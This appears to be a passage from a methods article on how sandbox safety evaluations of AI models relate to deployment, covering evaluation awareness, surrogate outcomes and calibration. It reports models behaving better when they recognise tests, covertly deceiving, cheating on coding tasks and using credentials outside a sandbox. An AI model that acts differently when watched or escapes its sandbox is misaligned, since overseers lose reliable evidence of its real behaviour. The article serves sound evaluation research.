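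Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 15% of all other runs. It never mistakes real use for a test. An intervention makes it better at recognising tests and changes nothing else.

| | Without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runs in which the model recognises a test | 20% | 60% |
| Sandbox misbehaviour | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13% | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9% |
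| Deployment misbehaviour | 15% | 15% |

The sandbox rate falls by 4 points, while behaviour in deployment does not change. With 2,000 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the fall is about 2.1 to 5.9 points, so the result is statistically significant. A developer who believed that noise had shrunk the effect, and divided it by a reliability of 0.8, would report a fall of 5 points, which is even further from the true change of zero.

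Recognition can also hide a real improvement. If an intervention cuts misbehaviour from 15% to 11% when the model doesn't recognise a test, but also lowers recognition from 60% to 20%, the sandbox rate rises from 9% to 9.8%. The sandbox estimate can be wrong even when recognition is equal in both arms. If the model recognises 60% of tests in both arms and the intervention cuts misbehaviour in the remaining runs from 15% to 7.5%, the sandbox rate falls by 3 points, while the deployment rate falls by 7.5 points.

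### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for the gap between tests and deployment. They take the same tasks and present them in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble deployment:

Evaluation Differential = rate in test-like contexts − rate in deployment-like contexts

Under the definition, the model has to behave differently but doesn't have to recognise anything. The grader has to score the same output the same way in both contexts, because otherwise grading error would count as a difference in behaviour.

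A score averaged over test-like and deployment-like contexts hides the differential between them. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test-like context and never in a deployment-like one, while another misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of each context, both models score 50%, but the first has a differential of 100 points and the second has none. More runs won't distinguish them unless the developer reports the two contexts separately. A hidden differential can seriously undermine a safety threshold. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, well below a limit of 10%. If its differential is −20 points, it will scheme in 25% of comparable situations in deployment.

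For an intervention, what matters is whether the differential changes:

sandbox effect = deployment effect + change in the Evaluation Differential

In the invented example, the differential goes from 13 − 15 = −2 points to 9 − 15 = −6 points. That change of −4 accounts for the entire sandbox effect. If the differential had been −2 in both arms, it would have cancelled, as a constant grading bias does.

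The differential is hard to measure because the deployment-like contexts are usually still tests, which a model may also recognise. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no natural deployment version to compare.

### Evidence that interventions change recognition

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Covert action means deliberately hiding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across more than 180 test environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7%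 to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models also became more aware of being tested after this training, though the announcement doesn't include a figure. To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they inserted them. In a separate set of conversations representative of real use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This was a 55% reduction, compared with about 97% in the main tests. OpenAI warns that the two measures use different methods and aren't directly comparable, but names awareness as one possible reason for the smaller reduction.

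Whether awareness could explain all of o3's improvement depends on which tests the model learned to recognise. If recognition were unrelated to how tempting a test was, the trained model would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests, even if it never misbehaved in the ones it recognised. But the most tempting scenarios may also be the most obviously artificial. If the newly recognised runs were exactly those in which o3 would have misbehaved, a rise in recognition of 12.6 percentage points would explain the whole improvement.

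Ordinary training can also change how readily a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI saw this recognition rise after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of the open model OLMo-3, in which stated awareness of being tested was negligible after initial training, rose with fine-tuning on example answers, fell with training on preferences and rose again with reinforcement learning. When a developer compares a model before and after any of these stages, the two versions may therefore differ in how aware they are of being tested.

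Stated awareness can also move in the opposite direction from recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. The question may have alerted the models, so 45.5% may overstate how often Opus 4.6 had recognised a test while working. But the fall in unprompted mentions is weak evidence that recognition fell.

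Anthropic has also looked for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found them in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The last figure supports the invented example's assumption that models rarely mistake ordinary use for a test.

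In the newest system cards, which developers publish with their models, better test results often come with more awareness of being tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measure based on internal activity for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. By this measure, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

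### Varying test cues at random

A developer can add a cue, such as a line saying the prompt is part of a test, to a random half of the runs in each arm. Because the assignment is random, any difference in behaviour between the halves comes from the cue, apart from sampling error. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added such a note to every prompt. Almost all the models tested became more likely to mention being evaluated, and their measured bias fell.

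peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, compared two versions of Claude Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos. The test was a coding environment that tempted the models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
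| With the line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

The apparent improvement from one version to the next doubles when the prompt announces a test. A developer therefore can't assume that recognising a test affects both versions equally. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and the line announcing the test was chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests.

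If the developer can measure recognition, they can also estimate what would happen if the model recognised no tests. Suppose a cue raises recognition in the invented example from 20% to 70% without the intervention, and from 60% to 90% with it. Misbehaviour then falls from 13% to 8% without the intervention, and from 9% to 6% with it. In both arms, each extra 10 points of recognition lowers misbehaviour by 1 point. Extrapolating to zero recognition gives 15% misbehaviour in both arms, so the false effect disappears.

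This calculation assumes that the cue affects behaviour only through recognition, and that recognition has the same effect in runs where the cue causes it as in runs where the model would have recognised the test anyway. A cue that announces a test may break the first assumption by acting as an instruction to behave well. The measure of recognition must also capture the same share of cases with and without the cue. If the model mentions half of its recognitions without the cue and all of them with it, the measured recognition rates are 10% without the cue and 70% with it in one arm, and 30% and 90% in the other. Extending each arm's line to zero recognition then gives 13.8% and 10.5%, a false fall of 3.3 points. Randomising the cue can show that awareness affects behaviour in a sandbox without any measure of recognition, but removing that effect requires a good measure.

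### More realistic tests

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests resemble deployment among the main remedies. In the invented example, if more realistic scenarios reduced recognition from 20% to 2% without the intervention and from 60% to 6% with it, the false effect would shrink from 4 points to 0.4. But the scenarios have to reduce recognition in both arms. If recognition fell to 5% without the intervention and stayed at 60% with it, the false effect would grow to 5.5 points.

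Contrived scenarios can become useless for a new model. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent what it would do in a real situation. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. That is only one task, but we would expect this pattern if a model had learned to recognise the traps.

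Tests that replay real conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, contain fewer artificial clues, but this approach is harder to apply to rare and dangerous acts. A sandbox has to stop an agent from doing real harm, so a capable model can look for signs that its actions have no real consequences.

Developers can also limit what a model learns about tests during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score safer on safety benchmarks, without the models saying they were being tested. An intervention that adds such documents to one arm's training data could therefore raise that arm's safety score.

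### Suppressing recognition

Researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity as it runs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said far less often that it was being tested, and misbehaviour rose in some cases. The effect can differ between behaviours. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

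Partly suppressing recognition leaves part of the false effect in place. If steering halves recognition in both arms of the invented example, the sandbox rates become 14% and 12%, and the remaining 2-point fall is still entirely false. Steering can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness, so the developer needs to compare it with steering of equal strength in an unrelated direction.

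It is also hard to check how much recognition remains. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict whether the sign would appear, using the model's internal activity at 11 earlier points across the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. They tried ten simple classifiers, 22 readouts that translate the activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. None consistently beat chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues. A low reading from such a detector therefore doesn't establish that steering has removed recognition.

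### Splitting results by stated awareness

In the invented example, discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test would remove the false effect if the model stated every recognition, since 15% of the remaining runs in each arm would show misbehaviour. If the model states only half of its recognitions, the remaining runs still include many in which it recognised the test. Their misbehaviour rates are 13.9% without the intervention and 10.7% with it, so discarding runs removes only 0.8 points of the 4-point false effect.

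Splitting can also create an effect where the full comparison shows none. Suppose half the scenarios are blatant and provoke misbehaviour in 20% of runs, while the other half are subtle and provoke it in 4%. Neither the intervention nor recognition changes these rates, so both arms misbehave in 12% of runs overall. The model recognises only blatant scenarios, 20% of them without the intervention and 80% with it. Discarding the recognised runs removes far more blatant scenarios from the second arm:

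| | Without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant runs left, per 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Subtle runs left, per 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Misbehaviour in the runs left | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The 4.4-point fall comes entirely from the sorting. Statisticians warn against this kind of comparison because it groups runs by something the intervention has changed. Comparing the arms within each scenario would solve the problem here, but it would not if runs of the same scenario also differed in ways that affect both recognition and behaviour.

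*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* corrects a similar mistake. Across 3,110 runs, GPT-5 took covert actions slightly less often when it said it was being tested for alignment, which had first looked like evidence that awareness made it behave better. Apollo Research reanalysed the data and found that differences between environments explained the correlation. Most individual environments showed no significant relationship. In one, covert actions were more common when the model said it was being tested, because it reasoned longer about the ethical conflict in runs where it went on to break the rule.

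If splitting runs by awareness doesn't change the result, that is therefore only weak evidence that awareness is harmless. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) excluded runs that a grader had flagged for awareness, and the gap under study remained, but the paper acknowledges that grader error and selection might have affected the result.

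### How much of the improvement awareness explains

The best evidence that awareness explains only part of the measured improvement is that Sonnet 4.5, with recognition suppressed, still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Anthropic concluded that awareness accounts for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement. If some recognition survived the steering, awareness would account for more of the improvement than the test suggests. Deception also fell on OpenAI's production-like conversations, which points to a real improvement because those prompts didn't include the elaborate scenarios of the main tests.

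Results from other models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of awareness in both arms for the particular model and behaviour.

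Mythos 5.2's lower rate of sandbox violations is hard to interpret without a measurement of how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suppose awareness had no effect on the older model and stopped the behaviour completely in the newer one. If Mythos 5.2 recognised the scenarios as tests at the 43% rate from the audit transcripts, awareness would lower the figure from 21% to 12%, about half of the fall. To explain the whole fall, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 85% of the scenarios, or be especially good at recognising the ones where it would otherwise have used outside credentials or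 files. Either is possible, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, which may have made them look more like tests than the audits did. cheema argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

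## Choosing the assumption that links the sandbox to deployment

Even a perfect measurement of an intervention's effect in the sandbox doesn't show what its effect will be in deployment. To forecast that, a developer needs records of how sandbox behaviour relates to behaviour in real use, and an assumption about which part of that relationship will stay the same after the intervention.

Suppose the coding agent handles 1,000 recurring workflows, such as a nightly upgrade of a company's software libraries. Before the intervention, the developer ran a sandbox copy of each workflow once and then checked the next real run. Assume the labels contain no errors.

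| | False report in real use | None in real use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report in the sandbox | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| None in the sandbox | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

With the intervention, the share of sandbox copies with a false report falls from 24% to 17%. The old version's rate in real use was 20%, and nobody has run the new version there. The forecast for the new version depends on whether the developer assumes that the rates along the rows or the rates down the columns will stay the same.

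### Surrogacy and comparability

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for replacing a slow medical outcome with a faster one. Once we know the proxy, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome. This is surrogacy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, add a second condition for researchers who learn the link between proxy and outcome from a separate dataset. Comparability requires that link to be the same in both datasets. If Y is the outcome in real use and S is the sandbox result, the two conditions are:

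- surrogacy: Y is independent of the arm, given S
- comparability: Y is independent of the dataset, given S

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that surrogacy makes the relationship the same in both arms, and comparability makes it the same in both datasets. Either condition may hold only among similar cases, so analysts usually also adjust for characteristics the intervention can't affect, such as a workflow's programming language.

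Let μ(s) be the average outcome in the old records among workflows with sandbox result s. If the arms are otherwise alike, then

deployment effect = average of μ(S) with the intervention − average of μ(S) without it.

For a yes-or-no proxy this becomes

deployment effect = (μ(1) − μ(0)) × sandbox difference.

Here μ(1) is 160/240, or 67%, and μ(0) is 40/760, or 5.3%. The difference is 0.614, so the forecast is that the real rate falls by 0.614 × 7 = 4.3 points, from 20% to 15.7%.

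Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location and estimated the link between early and later employment from three others. Using six quarters of early data, they came close to the effect that the experiment measured over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. Surrogacy is fairly plausible there because training could affect later employment partly through early employment.

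### Measurement stability

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, study proxies that the outcome causes. A burned field looks different in a satellite image, but the image doesn't make anyone burn a field. They therefore assume that the outcome produces the proxy in the same way in both datasets, which they call measurement stability. If the old records cover only one arm, they also need the intervention to affect the proxy only through the outcome:

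- measurement stability: S is independent of the dataset, given Y and the arm
- no direct effect: S is independent of the arm, given Y

Let p₁ be the share of workflows with a real false report that also had one in the sandbox, and p₀ the share of the others that had one in the sandbox. Then

deployment rate = (sandbox rate − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

deployment effect = sandbox difference / (p₁ − p₀).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the sandbox in place of the grader. Here p₁ is 160/200, or 80%, and p₀ is 80/800, or 10%. The forecast is a fall of 7/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10 points, which would halve the real rate from 20% to 10%.

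The same records and sandbox result therefore imply a fall of 4.3 points under one assumption and 10 points under the other. More sandbox runs would not make the two forecasts agree.

### The cost of using the wrong assumption

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, show that the two kinds of stability across datasets can both hold only if the outcome is equally common in both datasets or the proxy reveals it perfectly. The workflow example shows why. If the real rate fell to 10% and the column rates held, the sandbox would flag 80 of the 100 workflows with a real false report and 90 of the 900 others. Only 47% of the flagged workflows would have a real false report, compared with 67% before. The calculation for OpenAI's deception monitor showed the same loss of precision.

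The error from choosing wrongly depends on the squared correlation between proxy and outcome in the old records, which is 0.43 here:

- If measurement stability holds, the surrogacy formula gives 0.43 times the true effect.
- If surrogacy holds, the measurement-stability formula gives 1/0.43, or 2.3, times the true effect.

The first mistake is common in economics. Rambachan and colleagues surveyed papers in leading general-interest journals from 2015 to 2024 that used data from satellites, phones and similar sources to measure outcomes. In half of these papers, researchers trained a model to predict the outcome from the proxy and then compared average predictions between the arms, which amounts to using the proxy as a surrogate.

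Rambachan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in Punjab that paid farmers not to burn crop residue. The common method estimated that the payments reduced burning by 7.5 percentage points (standard error 3.8). Their method estimated about 14 points (standard error 7.8), so the common estimate was 47% smaller. Their theory explains this gap as attenuation, but both estimates are imprecise, and nobody had observed burning reliably enough to know the true effect.

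An anti-poverty experiment in Andhra Pradesh allowed a better check because poverty there was also measured directly. The estimates from satellite data had the same sign as the direct estimates and a similar size, though they too were imprecise. In some simulations based on that experiment, the common method's 95% intervals never contained the true effect, even though the simulations were built so that measurement stability held.

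When an analyst applies the surrogacy formula within subgroups, attenuation can reverse the sign of the estimated average effect. Suppose an intervention cuts false reports by 10 points in long sessions and raises them by 4 points in short sessions, which are equally common. The true average effect is a fall of 3 points. If the squared correlation is 0.2 for long sessions and 0.8 for short ones, the formula gives a fall of 2 points for long sessions and a rise of 3.2 points for short ones, so the estimated average effect is a rise of 0.6 points.

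### Language-model predictions in place of human responses

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, apply surrogacy to experiments that replace people with a language model. They used an archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy, which had randomly assigned visitors to different headlines for the same article. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. Persson and colleagues asked gpt-4o-mini ten times to predict each headline's click rate and averaged the ten predictions.

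They then calibrated the predictions by fitting three functions that each convert a prediction into an expected human click rate. One was linear, and the other two, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, could take almost any shape.

| Method | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 points | 39% |
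| Linear calibration | −0.056 points | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 points | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 points | 68% |

With flexible calibration, the best estimates were still about a third smaller than the human effect. Persson and colleagues say that this calibration closes the gap, in the sense that the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

They also ran a falsification test, which can reject surrogacy but can't confirm it. They fitted each calibration on the earliest 80% of the tests and checked whether its predictions were right on average for the latest 20%. The linear calibration was off by 3.8 standard errors and failed. The random forest was off by 1.6 and the boosted trees by 1.4, so both passed. The test checks only the average click rate, but the developer wants the difference between headlines. A calibration that is too high for one headline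 and too low for the other could pass and still give the wrong effect.

Averaging several predictions for each headline reduces the noise that flattens the calibration. For a linear calibration, Persson and colleagues prove that the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the reliability of the averaged predictions, after adjusting for background characteristics. If a single prediction has a reliability of 0.25, a true effect of 4 points is estimated as 1 point. Averaging ten predictions raises the reliability to 0.77 and the estimate to 3.1 points. Testing more headlines doesn't correct the underestimate, because the noise still flattens the slope by which the developer multiplies the difference between the arms.

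In a deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, the average estimate was about 0.02 with one prediction per case and 0.28 with 200. In the headline data, most of the improvement came from the first few predictions. A developer who calibrates sandbox results against deployment can reduce the same error by running each scenario several times, both when fitting the calibration and when testing the intervention.

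Persson and colleagues conclude that an experiment on people is correct by design, while one on model responses is "correct only by assumption". Applying an A/B test's result to later months or other users also requires assumptions, but randomisation guarantees an unbiased comparison for the people in the test. A calibrated proxy has no similar guarantee, and past data can't provide one for a new kind of intervention. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls the headline data a near-ideal case because the interventions were short texts that resembled one another. Most sandbox results will be harder to calibrate, especially for a safety intervention unlike any the developer has deployed.

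### Which structure fits a sandbox

Dell and Rambachan advise researchers to ask whether the outcome produces the measurement or the measurement only predicts the outcome. When a grader reads real transcripts, the behaviour produces the label, so measurement stability is the natural assumption to start with. Surrogacy fits a sandbox whose output is later used, for example when an agent writes code in a test environment and the developer then ships it.

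Most sandboxes fit neither description, because a false report in a sandbox copy doesn't cause one in the real workflow, or vice versa. Both reports can come from the model's dispositions, its tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain situations. Athey and colleagues describe a similar case, in which education improves skills and skills raise wages. Researchers see only a written and an oral exam, which predict wages but don't cause them.

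Surrogacy fails in this case because one clean sandbox run may be luck. Among workflows with a clean run, the old version is more likely than the new one to have a strong tendency to make false reports, so knowing the arm still helps predict behaviour in real use. Measurement stability fails for a similar reason. A false report in real use may come from a strong tendency or from bad luck, and the intervention changes how often each is the cause.

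There is a simple correction if two conditions hold. Each workflow's chance of a false report in real use must rise in a straight line with its chance in the sandbox, and the intervention must move both chances along that line. Then

deployment effect = surrogacy forecast / reliability of the sandbox results.

Suppose the developer builds a second, independent sandbox copy of each workflow and finds a reliability of 0.60. The forecast becomes 4.3/0.60, or 7.2 points.

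| Assumption | Forecast fall in real use |
|---|---|
| Surrogacy and comparability | 4.3 points |
| Shared disposition, reliability 0.60 | 7.2 points |
| Measurement stability | 10 points |

The shared-disposition forecast is the best starting point for a typical sandbox, but its second condition can easily fail. An intervention that makes the model better at recognising tests changes the sandbox rate without changing the deployment rate. Training on scenarios close to the test can do the same, as in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues.

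Task difficulty can also mislead the developer. If hard workflows produce false reports in both the sandbox and deployment, results in the two will correlate even if an intervention that improves one does nothing for the other. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the related point that an unobserved common cause of short-term and long-term outcomes breaks surrogacy and can make the estimated effect too large, even if the short-term outcomes carry the whole effect of the treatment. The true fall could therefore be smaller than all three forecasts.

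Using several different tests is safer than relying on one. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the website would probably reduce the error from measuring clicks alone. For the coding agent, the developer could add scenarios that don't resemble the training data, or tasks from real customers.

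The old records are of little use in choosing between the assumptions. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when no dataset contains the arm, the proxy and the outcome together. Measurement stability can be tested to some extent. In the workflow example, a sandbox rate clearly below 10% would contradict it, because it would imply a negative rate in real use. A proxy that records more than a yes or no allows a stronger check, because different ways of summarising it should give the same effect.

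### The surrogate paradox

An intervention can improve a proxy that is positively related to the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the surrogate paradox and shows that it can occur even when the proxy meets several formal criteria for a good surrogate.

The best-known example comes from heart medicine, where patients who had more extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Doctors also had a plausible mechanism, because these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Drugs that suppressed the beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

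The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on 1,498 patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying and 3.6 times the risk of dying from an arrhythmia. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* attributes deaths to arrhythmias that the drugs provoked.

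A surrogacy forecast leaves out this kind of direct effect. In the workflow example, suppose the forecast correctly predicts a fall of 4.3 points from everything the sandbox captures. If the intervention also causes false reports in another 6% of workflows, through very long sessions that the sandbox never includes, the real rate will rise by 1.7 points. The sandbox would still show an improvement, and its results might predict quite well which workflows go wrong.

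A proxy that predicts outcomes for individual cases may still be a poor guide to the effects of interventions. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes how a treatment's toxicity could grow in proportion to its benefit on the proxy, so that larger improvements in the proxy would not improve survival. Detecting this requires comparing effects on the proxy with effects on the outcome across many interventions.

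*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors often extended CAST's result to groups that the trial had not studied. CAST doesn't show that these drugs harm every heart patient, let alone that proxies are useless. For an AI developer, the lesson is to look for harms outside the sandbox's scope before relying on a forecast, particularly when the intervention is new.

### The scale on which the effect carries over

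Developers often have no records that match sandbox results to deployment results, and know only how common the behaviour is in deployment. They then have to assume that some measure of the intervention's effect is the same in both settings. Suppose an intervention cuts misbehaviour in the sandbox from 40% to 20%, and the deployment rate without it is 0.1%.

If the intervention lowered the rate by as many percentage points in deployment as in the sandbox, the deployment rate would fall by 20 points, from 0.1% to −19.9%, which is impossible. If it lowered both rates by the same proportion, the deployment rate would halve to 0.05%.

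In the sandbox, the odds of misbehaviour fall from 0.667 (0.40/0.60) to 0.25 (0.20/0.80), so the odds ratio is 0.375. If that ratio is the same in deployment, the odds there fall from 0.001001 to 0.000375, a rate of about 0.038%. The developer would then expect 375 cases in a million sessions, instead of the 500 implied by a constant ratio of rates.

The model may instead misbehave when the pressure on it exceeds a threshold. If pressure is normally distributed in each setting, and the intervention raises the threshold by the same number of standard deviations in both, the deployment rate falls to about 117 cases in a million.

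Less provocative scenarios reduce this disagreement. The table compares the original sandbox with one in which the intervention cuts misbehaviour from 2% to 1%.

| What stays constant | Deployment rate if the sandbox shows 40% to 20% | Deployment rate if the sandbox shows 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | Impossible | Impossible |
| Ratio of rates | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| Odds ratio | 0.038% | 0.050% |
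| Shift in a normal threshold | 0.012% | 0.039% |

Detecting the change with 80% probability takes about 2,300 runs per arm in the milder sandbox and about 80 in the provocative one. A developer could therefore use provocative scenarios to test whether an intervention has any effect and milder ones to estimate how large the effect is.

The choice of scale should reflect how the intervention works. A filter that catches half of all violations, however common they are, would give a constant ratio. Training that makes a model more resistant to pressure might be closer to the threshold model. The developer can also compare scenarios with different starting rates to see which scale fits. A starting rate of 10% would fall to 5% under a constant ratio and to 4% under a constant odds ratio. Distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 3,500 runs with the intervention, even if the starting rate is known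 exactly, and the scale that fits better must still hold down to 0.1%.

A constant ratio can also fail when the sandbox and deployment contain different mixes of misbehaviour. Suppose the intervention removes 60% of flagrant cases and 10% of mild ones in both settings. If 80% of sandbox cases are flagrant, the sandbox rate falls from 40% to 20%. If only 20% of deployment cases are flagrant, the deployment rate falls from 0.1% to 0.08%, a reduction of 20% instead of 50%. All the single-scale forecasts predict a larger reduction than this. The developer could predict the deployment reduction correctly by estimating the reduction separately for flagrant and mild cases and weighting each by its share in deployment.

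## Learning the link from past interventions

A developer who has tested many interventions both in a sandbox and on live users can compare each intervention's sandbox effect with its deployment effect. If large sandbox effects have usually come with large deployment effects, a new sandbox result is evidence about deployment, whatever the mechanism. Schultzberg calls this property trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where researchers look for the same pattern across clinical trials.

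With such a record, the developer doesn't have to choose between surrogacy and measurement stability. But the next intervention must come from the same population as the recorded ones, which Schultzberg describes as the strongest assumption in the analysis.

### Why agreement with human labels is not enough

Developers usually validate a grader by checking that it agrees with people about individual outputs. Even when a grader passes this check, two interventions that raise its scores equally can have opposite effects in deployment. Suppose a grader correctly marks every reply from a customer-support agent, and human reviewers agree with it. Giving the agent the current refund policy raises the share of correct replies in the sandbox by 4 points, and more customers get their problems solved in deployment. Making the agent quote the policy at length also raises the share by 4 points, but customers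 in deployment stop reading and contact the company again.

Prentice's criterion requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the sandbox measure. Meeting it within each intervention doesn't guarantee that sandbox effects predict deployment effects across interventions either. In a counterexample from Schultzberg, every intervention meets the criterion and has a sandbox effect of 1 or 2 points, but half the interventions produce a 1-point gain for users and half a 1-point loss, regardless of the size of the sandbox effect. The sandbox effect therefore can't be used to predict even the sign of the deployment effect. Conversely, sandbox and deployment effects can match exactly across interventions even though the criterion fails within each one.

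An imperfect grader doesn't change the correlation between sandbox and deployment effects if its J is the same for every intervention and in both arms. The correlation weakens if J varies between interventions, for instance because the developer keeps updating the grader. In Schultzberg's example, a J that averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower the squared correlation only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57.

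### Removing the noise from the record

In that example, a company has records of 200 past changes to a support agent. The sandbox effect is the change in the share of replies that a grader passes, and the deployment effect is the change in the share of customers whose problem stays solved for a week without a human stepping in. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| | Sandbox effects | Deployment effects |
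|---|---|---|
| Variance of true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Sampling variance | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance in the record | 5 | 0.18 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The covariance between the two sets of true effects is 0.465. The recorded effects have the same covariance on average, because the sampling errors of a sandbox test and a live test on separate data are normally unrelated. The squared correlation is the squared covariance, 0.216, divided by the product of the variances:

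- true effects: 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60
- recorded effects: 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

Noise makes each recorded variance equal to the true variance divided by the measurement's reliability. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, this multiplies the squared correlation by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is why it fell from 0.60 to 0.24 in the earlier illustration.

The developer can reverse this because every test comes with a standard error. Subtracting the average squared standard error from each recorded variance gives 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. The resulting correlation is the same as with Spearman's formula, and the developer also gets the corrected variances needed for a forecast.

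Schultzberg simulated the correction on records of 200 interventions. In the table, the noise ratio is the sampling variance divided by the variance of true effects, and the typical error is the root mean squared error.

| True squared correlation | Noise ratio | Average uncorrected | Average corrected | Typical error uncorrected | Typical error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
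| 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The correction removes most of the bias, but in the last row it increases the typical error. When the link is weak and the noise is heavy, the corrected estimate varies so much between records that a developer should rely more on its interval. When the true value was 0.5 and the noise ratio was 1, the nominal 95% intervals contained that value 92 to 94% of the time.

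The standard errors also have to be right. When the reported ones were 20% too small, the corrected squared correlation averaged 0.34 instead of 0.60. Understating them makes the sandbox look less useful than it is, which makes a developer too cautious.

### Shrinking the forecast for a new result

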